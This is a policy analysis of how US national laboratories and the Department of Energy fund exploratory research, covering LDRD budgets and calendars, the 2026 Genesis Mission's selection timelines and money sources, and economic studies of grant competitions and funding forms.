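In fiscal 2014, the laboratories spent $526.9 million on 1,662 Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) projects. Los Alamos put 5.73 per cent of its costs into LDRD, and Fermilab 0.06 per cent. By 2023, LDRD spending had reached $872 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report to Congress* (2023). By 2025, it was almost twice the 2014 figure, before adjusting for inflation.

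| Laboratory | LDRD rate, 2014 | LDRD rate, 2025 | Spending, 2025 | Average per project, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 5.54% | 5.92% | $176.8 million | $716,000 |
| Los Alamos | 5.73% | 5.54% | $227.3 million | $513,000 |
| Sandia | 5.63% | 5.48% | $265.4 million | $495,000 |
| Oak Ridge | 2.95% | 3.07% | $65.4 million | $301,000 |
| Berkeley | 3.00% | 2.43% | $29.3 million | $242,000 |
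| Argonne | 3.87% | 2.84% | $34.2 million | $179,000 |
| Fermilab | 0.06% | 0.74% | $3.0 million | $108,000 |

The three NNSA laboratories spent two-thirds of the money in both years. Their staff told the commission that weapons programmes offer few chances for independent research, so the laboratories rely on LDRD to attract good scientists. LDRD also gives new employees open research to do while they wait for a security clearance, which can take a year or more. In 2013, it supported 57 per cent of the postdoctoral researchers at Los Alamos but only 13 per cent at Berkeley Lab.

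At Fermilab's planned rates, Argonne's average would pay for about seven months of one scientist's time and Berkeley Lab's for about nine. Either amount is enough for a fair number of small interpretability experiments, but not for a team.

### Waiting for October

Scientists compete for LDRD money, usually once a year. At Brookhaven, for example, Schoonen (2025) invited staff on 25 November 2025 to propose projects of up to $250,000 a year for at most two years, in *FY27 Type B Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) Proposals*. Three-page proposals were due on 13 February 2026. The selection committee hoped to decide by mid-March, but every project had to start on 1 October.

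The decision would therefore come about 110 days after the call, roughly half the time it took in the faster of DOE's two computing competitions in 2024. The winners would then wait 200 days for the new fiscal year. If Brookhaven keeps the same calendar next year, a scientist who had an idea the day after the deadline could not start work on it through this competition until October 2027, almost 20 months later.

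Berkeley Lab takes longer to choose. According to its *FY27 Resources*, scientists in the computing area had to submit a short pre-proposal by 6 February 2026 and defend it a week later in a four-minute talk. Those who advanced wrote a full proposal and gave a second talk, and senior managers then reviewed the candidates. The laboratory scheduled its final selection for 1 June, 194 days after issuing the call. According to SLAC's *Proposals*, SLAC started later, issuing its call on 19 February and setting a deadline of 30 April for full proposals.

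A proposal to a laboratory's discretionary fund has a much better chance than one to DOE's AI call, which funded about 2 per cent of the teams. Berkeley Lab's 113 awards for fiscal 2026 are equal to two-thirds of the submissions. A new project's chances may be lower, because the awards include projects that began in earlier years. Some laboratories make scientists compete again to keep their funding. Jefferson Lab's *Laboratory Directed Research & Development* says staff must spend each award within the fiscal year and reapply for the next one.

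Faster routes exist, but they seem to be small. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory can start one-year feasibility studies mid-year to respond to a new problem. Its *LDRD FY25 Program Overview* (2026) reports 17 of these studies in fiscal 2025, which received 1 per cent of the fund, or about $100,000 each. The 20 largest team projects, which Livermore calls strategic initiatives, received 38 per cent. Berkeley Lab also expected to fund several projects outside its annual cycle.

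Review costs little. Livermore's managers and scientific leaders spend 3,000 hours on it. At the $217 an hour in the Fermilab example, that time would cost about $650,000, less than half a per cent of Livermore's fund. A laboratory could probably afford to review small proposals every month, so an annual calendar is harder to justify for them than for a strategic initiative that needs several million dollars.

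Scientists must also think about their next sponsor before they start a project. Schoonen asked Brookhaven's applicants to estimate the financial return and to position themselves for funding opportunities about a year after the project ends. Reviewers would consider whether DOE or another agency wanted the new skill. A good question about AI safety could lose to a less interesting one that is more likely to attract a sponsor.

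### AI projects since 2023

The laboratories have repeatedly used LDRD to fund AI work, mostly to apply AI to other sciences. Argonne National Laboratory's *2025 LDRD Annual Report* lists a project begun in fiscal year 2024 that built a language-model tool for analysing climate risk. Projects begun in fiscal year 2025 included a model that draws on scientific literature to design molecules, and language-model agents that gather information on nuclear proliferation.

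Two of Argonne's 2025 projects come closer to AI safety. One, SAFER-AI, developed a framework for assessing the risks of AI innovation. The other tried to make a language model for power systems more transparent. Argonne's list covers completed projects, so those that began in 2025 apparently lasted about a year or less. The list does not include their costs or when scientists first proposed them. If they were typical of Argonne's LDRD projects that year, they cost around $180,000 each.

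Some may have come through Argonne's Swift track, which gives scientists up to a year to do short-term research or explore an idea before they write a full proposal. A track like this can pay for the early results a scientist needs to persuade a sponsor.

Other laboratories have made similar choices. *AI for Nuclear Physics*, by Edwards, McSpadden and colleagues, proposed building Jefferson Lab's expertise in large language models and other general-purpose models so the lab could make better use of its physics data. At Livermore, where the average LDRD project received $715,150 in 2025, researchers are using AI agents on two supercomputers to automate fusion experiments. For 2026, Berkeley Lab chose a project to predict how much energy AI models use on large computers.

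These cases show that a laboratory can fund work on large AI models without waiting for a DOE programme on the subject, but not how long the researchers had waited for funding. The Brookhaven and Berkeley calendars suggest that a project in the main annual competition takes roughly eight months to get from the first written proposal to an October start.

### What the success stories prove

The best-known success is at Berkeley Lab, where early LDRD projects worth $484,000 helped the lab win the Joint BioEnergy Institute, a $250 million research centre, in 2007. Berkeley Lab also credits LDRD with starting the Materials Project, a database for designing new materials that now has over 650,000 registered users, and A-Lab, where AI guides robots that make materials.

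The ratio of 500 to one is not a rate of return. DOE awarded the institute by competition, so without Berkeley Lab's early work, much of the $250 million might have gone to a rival team with an equally good plan. Berkeley Lab's director, Steven Chu, was also pushing hard for renewable energy research and might have found the early money elsewhere. The $484,000 paid only for the projects that led to the institute. A fair calculation would include the projects that led nowhere, and the laboratory spent $23.6 million on LDRD in fiscal 2014 alone.

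Patents are a more systematic measure, though they have a similar weakness. In fiscal 2025, LDRD work contributed to 88 of Livermore's 147 patents, while LDRD received about 6 per cent of the laboratory's money. But much of the rest pays for work that seldom produces patents, such as maintaining weapons, and LDRD managers deliberately choose inventive projects. A patent also counts as an LDRD patent if the fund played a key role, even when a sponsor paid for later work.

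Livermore used LDRD to develop methods for comparing new and aged plutonium, and then found that the plutonium cores of US weapons would last longer than expected. According to Glauthier and colleagues, this contributed to the decision to abandon a planned factory that would have cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. The case is persuasive because the result was useful whether or not it brought the laboratory more money, but it is a single case picked by people who support the programme.

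DOE could easily find a comparison group among the scientists whose proposals managers narrowly reject each year. It could follow these scientists and those who narrowly won funding, and count the papers, later funding and abandoned ideas in each group over five years. When the commission reported, some laboratories tracked the money that followed their LDRD projects, but DOE did not collect those figures centrally.

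### A tax on sponsors, or too small a fund

In a report on the fiscal 2004 budget, the House Appropriations Committee called LDRD a "tax". Its members valued the research but disliked that laboratory directors could pool defence and civilian money that Congress had kept apart. DOE asked its customers at other agencies to acknowledge that LDRD benefited them and was consistent with their own appropriations. The committee's investigators found that only a little more than half of these customers could reliably certify that it was consistent with their appropriations. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

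GAO concluded in 2004 that the programme met its legal requirements and that laboratories told customers clearly what it cost, though this does not settle the objection to paying. Applying each laboratory's LDRD rate to its outside work suggests that outside sponsors paid about $174 million towards LDRD in fiscal 2025. Sandia's customers, chiefly the Department of Defense, accounted for $77 million of that. The department has been more sparing with its own laboratories, capping two similar funds at 3 and 2.5 per cent, according to GAO findings reported by ExecutiveGov.

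The opposite complaint came mainly from the weapons laboratories. After Congress lowered the cap in 2014, they cut the number and size of their projects and spent less on recruiting. The commission wanted Congress to restore the old cap of 6 per cent without overhead, or its equivalent.

The other 14 laboratories together spent 2.9 per cent of their costs on LDRD in 2025, less than half of what the law allows. Managers had told the commission that they kept the rate down partly to avoid driving customers away. Going to 6 per cent would have provided about $370 million more for research that scientists propose themselves, but the laboratories would have had to cover it by charging more for every sponsored project.

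## The Genesis Mission as a test of how fast the laboratories can move

A laboratory that wants more LDRD money has to charge its sponsors more, but DOE headquarters can fund new research by redirecting money that Congress has already provided. It appears to have done this in 2026 for the Genesis Mission, a programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within ten years. DOE chose most of the Genesis teams 127 days after calling for applications, compared with 205 and 266 days in its two computing competitions of 2024.

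### From the executive order to the first selections

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. On 10 December, DOE announced awards of more than $320 million. They included $30 million for Argonne to lead a group building AI models for science, and $40 million for four laboratories to set up the American Science Cloud, which will store models and data for other researchers. The awards came only 16 days after the order, but DOE had opened some of these competitions in 2024, as Zhang (2025) notes in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

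The competition for research projects is a better test because DOE ran all of it after the order. DOE issued the call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), on 17 March, covering 21 topics. It offers Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, during which a team must show that AI can improve a particular kind of research, and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. Phase I applications were due on 28 April, but DOE later moved the deadline to 1 May.

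DOE announced 278 selections on 22 July. On 8 October it added 12 Phase II awards totaling $159 million and six more Phase I awards, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The table compares the days elapsed from each call for Genesis and the 2024 competition in AI for science.

| Stage | AI for science, 2024 | Genesis Phase I, July selections | Genesis Phase II, October awards |
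|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-application or letter of intent due | Day 35 | None | Day 45 |
| Full application due | Day 98 | Day 45 | Day 63 |
| DOE announces its choices | Day 205 | Day 127 | Day 205 |

The July selections came 78 days sooner than the 2024 awards. DOE saved 53 of those days by dropping the pre-application and giving teams less time to write. The other 25 came from faster review and selection, even though DOE had many more applications to handle.

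The October awards took exactly as long as those in 2024 and are also the closer match in size, since the 2024 projects averaged about $6 million each. DOE did choose one much larger project in July, a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI in nuclear energy, so a large award does not have to be slow. But most of the evidence for speed comes from small, short projects.

The 45-day deadline was hard on anyone without a team. Phase I applicants needed partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or non-profits. Two interpretability researchers at Berkeley Lab, for example, could not have applied by themselves, even for a cheap experiment. Each institution could lead only one application per subtopic, so a laboratory with several good ideas on the same subtopic had to choose one before the deadline.

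Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that partners had to send letters of commitment, which he considers far more binding than the letters of support DOE used to request. DOE also advertised openly for reviewers, and Lockwood suspects it did so because so many of the usual experts had applied that too few were left to judge the applications.

### The chance of selection

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that DOE chose the 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. That gives a success rate of at most:

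278 ÷ 5,000 = 5.6%

This is better than the 2 per cent in the 2024 AI competition, but the two figures may not be comparable. In the Genesis call, DOE wanted every institution in a team to file its own application with an identical description of the research. If the 5,000 submissions include all of these applications and the average team filed three, about 1,670 teams applied and 17 per cent succeeded. DOE's announcements don't give the number of teams.

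Most of the work on applications went into proposals that were not funded. Phase I had no pre-application stage to screen out weaker ideas, so every losing team wrote a full application. If each of the 5,000 applications took one person a 40-hour week, together they took 200,000 hours, or 111 years of one scientist's work. DOE's faster timetable therefore shifted some of the work involved in choosing projects onto the applicants.

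### When the money reached the teams

DOE told Phase I applicants to budget for 1 July 2026 to 31 March 2027, but it announced its selections three weeks after that start date. In the announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), DOE added that selection did not commit it to fund any project and that it could still cancel during negotiations. National laboratories led 87 of the 278 projects. The laboratories receive the money through their contracts with DOE, usually after the same field work proposal and authorization that any other project requires.

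None of DOE's announcements gives a date when a team could start spending. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), issued on 24 November, lists 297 projects as launched. If "launched" means funded, all the teams had their money within 252 days of the call, but the word may mean only that DOE had selected them.

Even a few weeks' delay matters in Phase I, because teams that want to continue must apply for Phase II by 17 December, only 148 days after the July announcement. DOE plans to review each team's progress after six months, though a team can ask for up to three more months to finish an experiment. Only a small fraction will go on to Phase II. Projects that DOE does not choose will end, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). Their scientists will then need other project codes, most of them probably next spring.

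In some ways this design suits exploratory research. DOE can try many ideas and drop the failures before spending much on them. Teams get access to AI models and supercomputers along with their money, so they may not have to compete separately for machine time. But it is harder for the teams to stop than for DOE. At the Fermilab rates used earlier, $750,000 pays for about two and a half scientists for nine months. A scientist who concludes in the third month that her idea does not work has good reason to keep looking for a favourable result, since the December application is her best chance of keeping the work funded.

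### AI safety in the awards

Nearly all of the 21 topics apply AI to other subjects, such as geothermal energy, microbes or factory design. Cybersecurity for scientific AI comes closest to AI safety research. Here DOE wanted tools that search scientific models for weaknesses, detect tampering with training data, and detect attacks while a model is running. Safety researchers work on similar problems, including backdoors that make a model misbehave when it receives a certain input. But DOE's topic covered attacks by outsiders and did not include the possibility that a model might pursue something its developers never intended.

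Two other topics were described in terms of trust. One was for AI systems that write scientific software with guarantees of numerical correctness, and the other was for models that do mathematics reliably. Either could produce methods useful for safety, but neither included a call for research into what happens inside a model.

The projects DOE highlighted in July deal with nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion. At least nine of the 12 Phase II awards in October also apply AI to other sciences, including enzyme design, RNA, particle accelerators and quantum computing. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) describes the seven projects Brookhaven leads as research for microelectronics, nuclear and high energy physics, computational science, and atmospheric science. Some of the other small projects may concern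 AI security, since DOE invited such projects, but it is unclear whether any is mainly about interpretability.

Interpretability research would also have fit poorly with how DOE judges Phase I, because teams must measure an "AI advantage", such as better predictions or faster experiments. A team that found out why a model's predictions could not be trusted might have done valuable work without having an advantage to report.

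### Where the money came from

The executive order provided no money. A July 2025 tax and spending law had given DOE $150 million for AI models for science, mostly to prepare data, and NNSA $115 million for its own AI work. In insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), DOE names this law and its other appropriations as the sources of the December awards. DOE expected to fund the March call with $293.76 million from current and earlier budgets.

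The two rounds total about $614 million. Even if DOE spent all $150 million from the law on them, that would cover only about a quarter. According to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the innovation policy think tank IFP, most of the money came from DOE's regular annual budget, including money for work that the Office of Science was already funding, or from LDRD.

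Some of the December money would clearly have gone to other programmes under other names. Lockwood lists $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running programme that brings computing specialists together with other scientists, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment. Together they make up 30 per cent of the $320 million total. A relabelled programme may lose nothing, and its scientists may carry on as before, but the relabelling means that the total overstates how much new research DOE started.

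DOE may also have committed money that it does not yet have. If each of the other July awards was worth at least the Phase I minimum of $500,000, the July and October awards total about $360 million or more, well above the $293.76 million in the call. The nuclear energy figure could include contributions from companies. If it does not, DOE either found more money during the year or expects future budgets to pay for the later years of the large projects.

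### The dispute over diverted research funds

Congress gave DOE's nuclear physics programme $866 million for fiscal 2026, the most it had ever received and 5 per cent more than the year before. Yet DOE told researchers to expect cuts of a third in most of the programme's research budgets, according to the Division of Nuclear Physics' letter to Congress, *Support for research in nuclear physics*. The letter, which physicists began to circulate for signatures two weeks after the Genesis call, warned that more than a third of university research groups would lose their funding.

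The physicists attributed the cuts both to Congress's request that DOE give priority to running its nuclear physics facilities and to the lack of a separate appropriation for Genesis. They did not say how much each contributed. They had grants to protect, but they were in a good position to know what DOE had told them.

Genesis may well explain some of the drop in nuclear physics research funding, but DOE's figures make it unlikely to explain all of it. *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026) put research at 23 per cent of the nuclear physics budget, or about $199 million, in May 2026. *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026), presented to users of the Jefferson laboratory, put the share at 24 per cent by late June. If research had fallen by a third to reach $199 million, it would have lost about $100 million. That equals a third of the entire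 Genesis call, to which six DOE offices contributed, while nuclear physics has only about a tenth of the Office of Science's budget.

A general shortage of funds cannot explain the cuts either, because Congress slightly increased the Office of Science's budget for 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). Lockwood believes that DOE took money for the March call from its programme offices' research budgets, labelled it as Genesis money and let scientists compete to get it back. This fits the nuclear physicists' account, but it is his informed opinion, and he does not trace the money through DOE's financial records.

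*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs Genesis, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Three days later, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that he had spent months asking Congress for additional money. The request is consistent with his denial, but it suggests that the programme could not easily grow on the money it had.

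Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. Suppose DOE ends a grant for experiments on atomic nuclei and spends the money on an AI project in nuclear physics. An official could truthfully deny diverting the money, because it stayed in the field Congress provided it for, but the group that lost the grant would disagree. Some physicists did win Genesis money, but they had to propose an AI project to get it. One team, led by MIT, will use AI to speed up calculations of how the basic building blocks of matter behave.

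### Whether DOE could do it again

Some of the steps DOE took in 2026 would work just as well without taking money from anyone. It could drop the pre-application from other calls for small awards, offer computing time together with salaries, and review applications in 82 days instead of 107. An ordinary competition might then finish about two and a half months sooner, though with more wasted applications.

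The rest depended on power that only headquarters has. Officials there chose the topics and could decide how to use money within the broad categories Congress had set. They have sometimes gone further, as in fiscal 2025, when DOE moved more than $1 billion away from its main clean energy programmes against Congress's directions, according to *One Year into the Trump Administration*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists. A scientist with an idea outside the 21 topics gained nothing from this freedom, and if her programme helped to pay for Genesis, she may have had to wait longer for a project code. Even a scientist whose idea fit would have waited 240 days from the executive order to the first selections.

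DOE plans another round of applications in fiscal 2027, and its budget will probably be tight. The White House requested a 15 per cent cut for the Office of Science, while the House Appropriations Committee proposed a 1 per cent increase and asked for a briefing on future support for Genesis, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The request would also reduce DOE's research in mathematics and computing while funding a new office for AI and quantum technology, AIP reported. Federal agencies have pledged more than $5 billion to Genesis, but the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If he is right, a larger Genesis Mission will leave less money for other federally funded research, even if DOE chooses projects quickly.

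## Studies of how the form of funding affects exploration

The Genesis Mission sped up DOE's choice of projects, but scientists still had to propose a specific project before they got money. Economists have studied what happens without that requirement, mainly at universities. In the best-known comparison, biologists with long, flexible support published almost twice as many very highly cited papers as similar scientists with project grants, but also had more failures. In Japan, researchers with competitive project grants generally did more unusual work than those with guaranteed money, though this was not true of junior scientists or women.

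### Long-term support for biologists

In 1980, the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government sponsor of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. The method worked, NIH renewed his grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. NIH had in practice left him free to ignore its advice, but he believed he would have lost his funding if the project had failed.

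Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether a sponsor can encourage risky research. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit that supports selected biologists, usually for five years at a time, and lets them change projects as they wish. HHMI reviews them in about six weeks, using their five best papers and a short plan. The first review is lenient. About 15 per cent of investigators lost their appointment at that review, and 28 per cent of those who remained lost it at the second. HHMI funds those who lose their appointment for two more years while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project, typically for three to five years, and takes at least three months to review.

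HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison with everyone else would largely reflect that choice. Azoulay and colleagues had no list of the nominees whom HHMI narrowly rejected. Instead, they compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but still needed grants from NIH or elsewhere. They made the groups more alike in four steps:

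1. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, career age, degree and type of laboratory.
2. They removed 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners.
3. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. A prize winner with an estimated chance of 50 per cent counted nine times as much as one with a chance of 10 per cent.
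4. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out.

By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, the number among the most cited 5 per cent by 55 per cent, and the number among the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. HHMI investigators also moved further from their old subjects and had 35 per cent more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. These failures make the result more believable, because a sponsor that merely picked rising stars would not obviously cause them to fail more often.

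For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at similar rates. The HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so an evaluation at the end of a typical three-year grant could have missed the benefit.

HHMI investigators had more money, however, and published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. They also received long appointments, freedom and expert feedback all at once, so the study cannot show which of these mattered most. HHMI's judges may have picked scientists who were about to try something new anyway. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model can expand far beyond an elite. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that the quality of the feedback might fall if the programme grew a lot.

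### Competitive and guaranteed money in Japan

Japanese professors used to receive part of their research money as block funding, which came through their university without a project proposal. Around 2003, this was worth roughly $15,000 to $35,000 a year for a professor's research group. Professors could also compete for project grants, so the two kinds of funding can be compared within one country.

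In *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), Wang, Lee and Walsh surveyed scientists about how particular papers published between 2001 and 2006 were funded. Of the 7,652 people they contacted, 27 per cent replied, and the main analysis covered 1,334 papers. They called a project competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution.

They measured novelty by looking at which journals a paper cited together. For each pair of journals, they calculated:

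commonness = observed number of pairings ÷ number expected by chance

A paper scored high on novelty if some of its pairings were rare. Overall, competitively funded papers scored 0.35 points higher than block-funded ones, on a scale whose standard deviation was about 2.1. This is a modest difference, and it goes against the idea that competition always makes research more conventional. But the average concealed large differences between groups of researchers:

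| Lead researcher | Novelty of competitively funded papers relative to block-funded papers |
|---|---|
| Associate or full professor | +0.60 |
| Assistant professor | −0.34 |
| Man | +0.40 |
| Woman | −0.55 |
| At one of the seven leading universities | +0.89 |
| At another university | +0.25 |

The result for assistant professors is more reliable than the results for universities and women. The gap between universities could easily be due to chance. The result for women is also weak, because women led only 5 per cent of the papers and the gap lost statistical significance under other definitions of competitive funding.

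Wang and colleagues also asked whether each project had gone as planned, and 37 per cent had changed at least moderately. In these projects, junior researchers were at a much larger disadvantage with competitive funding, perhaps because they felt bound by what they had promised or were less skilled at managing a grant flexibly. However, researchers were not randomly assigned to either kind of funding, so the study cannot cleanly separate how grants affected the research from which ideas won grants. An unusual combination of journals also does not guarantee a good idea.

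European evidence on younger scientists differs. Veugelers and colleagues (2022) studied European Research Council grants, which last up to five years. According to the summary in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), the council's selection penalised risky research, but early-career scientists who won a grant were more likely to take risks than those who applied and failed. Established winners showed no such effect. A junior scientist may therefore benefit from a competitive grant if it lasts long enough and leaves room to change plans.

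### Recent work on risk and discretion

A renewal review can discourage changes of direction even when the original grant allows them. According to Haining Wang's *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that reviewers of NIH renewals appear to penalise investigators who change direction. DOE judges annual progress against approved objectives, which could have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

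At DOE's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), programme directors choose projects themselves and need not follow a panel's ranking. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed and those that reviewers called creative. These choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance. ARPA-E mostly supports energy technology, and short-term performance is a poor test of research that may take years to produce results. Still, the finding weakens the argument that a government sponsor must follow reviewers' average scores to avoid wasting money.

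### How much time proposals take

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2018) cites a survey which found that professors at leading US universities spend an average of 8 per cent of their total working time preparing proposals. This equals 19 per cent of their research time. In a 50-hour week, it would be four of about 21 research hours. National laboratory scientists seldom have classes to teach, so the same four hours would be a smaller share of their research time. But many need project money for their whole salary, which may lead them to write more proposals.

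The success rate determines how much of this work goes into each award:

hours per award = hours per proposal ÷ success rate

Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, point out that the success rate for proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of university science, fell from 26 to 19 per cent in fiscal 2025. If an average proposal takes 100 hours, scientists now spend about 526 hours writing proposals for each award, up from 385. Overhead payments do not reimburse universities for unsuccessful proposals, Allen and Taufer add, whereas a national laboratory's overhead may cover some of the time spent on them.

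Shorter application forms have not reliably saved time. In 2014, Australia's main medical research sponsor halved the length of its application, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals, both individually and in total. Two NSF divisions tried a short preliminary proposal in 2012, partly to reduce the workload, but it made little difference and they later abandoned it. DOE might also fail to save time if it shortens its forms but leaves the number and value of awards unchanged. A short deadline, like the 45 days in the Genesis call, does limit the hours anyone can spend on a proposal.

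### A model of the competition

Gross and Bergstrom offer an explanation for these failures. In their model, each scientist has an idea of a certain value and decides how much research time to give up for a stronger proposal. Good ideas are easier to present well than poor ones. Scientists put more work into their proposals as the award becomes more valuable and the competition gets tougher, however long or short the application form is.

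Suppose that ideas are worth between 25 and 100 units of science, with poor ideas common and excellent ones rare. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that reviewers always rank proposals correctly. If the sponsor can fund a share p of the scientists, the weakest idea that wins has the value:

cutoff = 100 × (1 − 0.75 × √p)

With money for 15 per cent of scientists, the cutoff is 71. A scientist with an idea worth 71 would give up as much as 71 units of other research to win. Everyone with a better idea must match her proposal, but can do so at a lower cost:

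research given up = cutoff² ÷ value of the idea

For an idea worth 90, this is 71² ÷ 90, or 56 units, so the award adds a net 34 units to science. These figures already allow for the clearer thinking that comes from writing a proposal, which Gross and Bergstrom assume makes up for a third of the effort.

The table applies the same method to three success rates and averages the results over all winners.

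| Share of scientists funded | Average value of a project | Research given up per award | Net gain per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 |
| 15% | 81 | 63 | 18 |
| 2% | 93 | 86 | 7 |

Tougher competition selects better projects, but the effort spent competing rises faster than the projects' value. When only 2 per cent of proposals are funded, scientists use up more than nine-tenths of the value of the winning projects by competing.

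Gross and Bergstrom chose the assumptions for illustration and did not estimate them from data. In this simple version, scientists who would lose do not apply, whereas hundreds of teams entered DOE's AI competition and lost. Real reviewers also make mistakes. In the full model, these mistakes partly help, because the best applicants gain less from polishing their proposals and stop sooner. This reduces the losses at very low success rates, but the net gain still falls as the competition gets tougher.

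In the model, a personal reward for winning, such as promotion, makes the outcome worse because everyone works harder on proposals without changing who wins. If the reward is worth 25 units and the sponsor funds 15 per cent of scientists, they give up an average of 85 units of research for projects worth 81, so the competition displaces more science than it produces. The personal reward may be large for a laboratory scientist whose salary depends on project codes.

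### Lotteries, past results and milestones

A partial lottery would reduce the effort. The sponsor could admit the best 45 per cent of ideas to a draw and fund a third of them. The average funded project would be worth 66 units instead of 81, but scientists would give up only 38 units per award, so the net gain would rise from 18 to 28. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany have used partial lotteries for riskier research. When Gross and Bergstrom wrote, they knew of no study that had measured whether lotteries are more efficient in practice.

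They also suggest rewarding completed research, so that people trying to win money put their effort into science. HHMI does something like this when it judges investigators by their best papers. Rewarding past work favours people with a track record, and a new laboratory employee might have little to show.

NSF is now trying another form of funding with its X-Labs, which receive money for reaching agreed milestones. A team can choose its own methods between milestones, but researchers exploring an unfamiliar question may not know which milestones make sense. The effect on exploration also depends heavily on how NSF treats a team that misses an early milestone. HHMI's lenient first review suggests that exploratory teams need some protection early on. The X-Labs are too new to show whether milestone funding can provide it.

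### Whether reviewers choose better projects

A competition can still be worthwhile if it keeps money away from weak projects. Wang and colleagues cite two studies that support this view. Li and Agha (2015) found that NIH projects with better review scores produced more citations, highly cited papers and patents. Park and colleagues (2015) studied the additional projects that NIH was able to fund under the 2009 stimulus law. These produced fewer papers, and fewer citations per paper, than the projects NIH had selected for its regular budget.

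Haining Wang reviews other results that are less encouraging. At NIH's heart institute, reviewers' rankings of 6,873 funded grants barely predicted which would lead to a highly cited paper. Given one grant that did and one that did not, comparing their rankings would have identified the right one 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. When the stimulus money let the same institute fund 165 projects below its usual cutoff, they had about as much citation impact per dollar as the 458 above it. In a statistical simulation, 59 per cent of 620 funded Australian grants would sometimes have been turned down by different reviewers.

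The two sets of results may be compatible. Reviewers could be good at rejecting weak proposals but poor at ranking strong ones, and most studies cover only the proposals that won. If so, the case for a basic quality check is good, but the case for a long contest among the best proposals is much weaker.

Haining Wang studied 10,625 machine-learning papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. He asked which papers the conference should have added if it had had 10 per cent more places. Those with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random selection. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the random selection.

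This is evidence against the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would reject. NSF has proposed trials of golden tickets for fiscal 2027. However, the evidence comes from conference papers, which describe finished research and are therefore easier to judge than plans. About 30 per cent of the rejected papers also had no traceable citation record, and average citations are a poor measure of the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are meant to find.

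Reviewers who recognise good work may still avoid risky work. The literature review *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) suggests that if reviewers are conservative, competitive funding may suit incremental research better than novel research. In that case, a laboratory would need both competitive projects and more flexible funding.

### Sources of money and the use of AI models

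Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited large, widely used AI models, and compared what the scientists did with the models according to who had funded the work.

Among papers with no identified funding, about 13 per cent extended a model, for example by training it further. The share was 4.7 percentage points higher for papers with only public funding and 6.3 points higher for those with only private funding, after adjusting for field, year and other differences. Publicly funded scientists were also 5 points more likely to use open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, while private funding made no clear difference. Scientists who received credits for a company's cloud computing were 3.8 points less likely to use open-weight models, while those who received hardware or supercomputer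 time were 1.1 points more likely.

Interpretability researchers need access to these numbers, so a grant of supercomputer time may be more useful to them than credits that work only with a company's closed models.

Trišović and Sivaloganathan acknowledge that their study shows only associations. Scientists who already plan to extend a model may seek private money, so the plan may lead to the funding. Scientists who receive credits from OpenAI naturally use its models, which are mostly closed. Many papers do not name a sponsor, and acknowledgements do not show funding from a company's internal budget. Funding explained less than one per cent of the variation in how scientists used the models.

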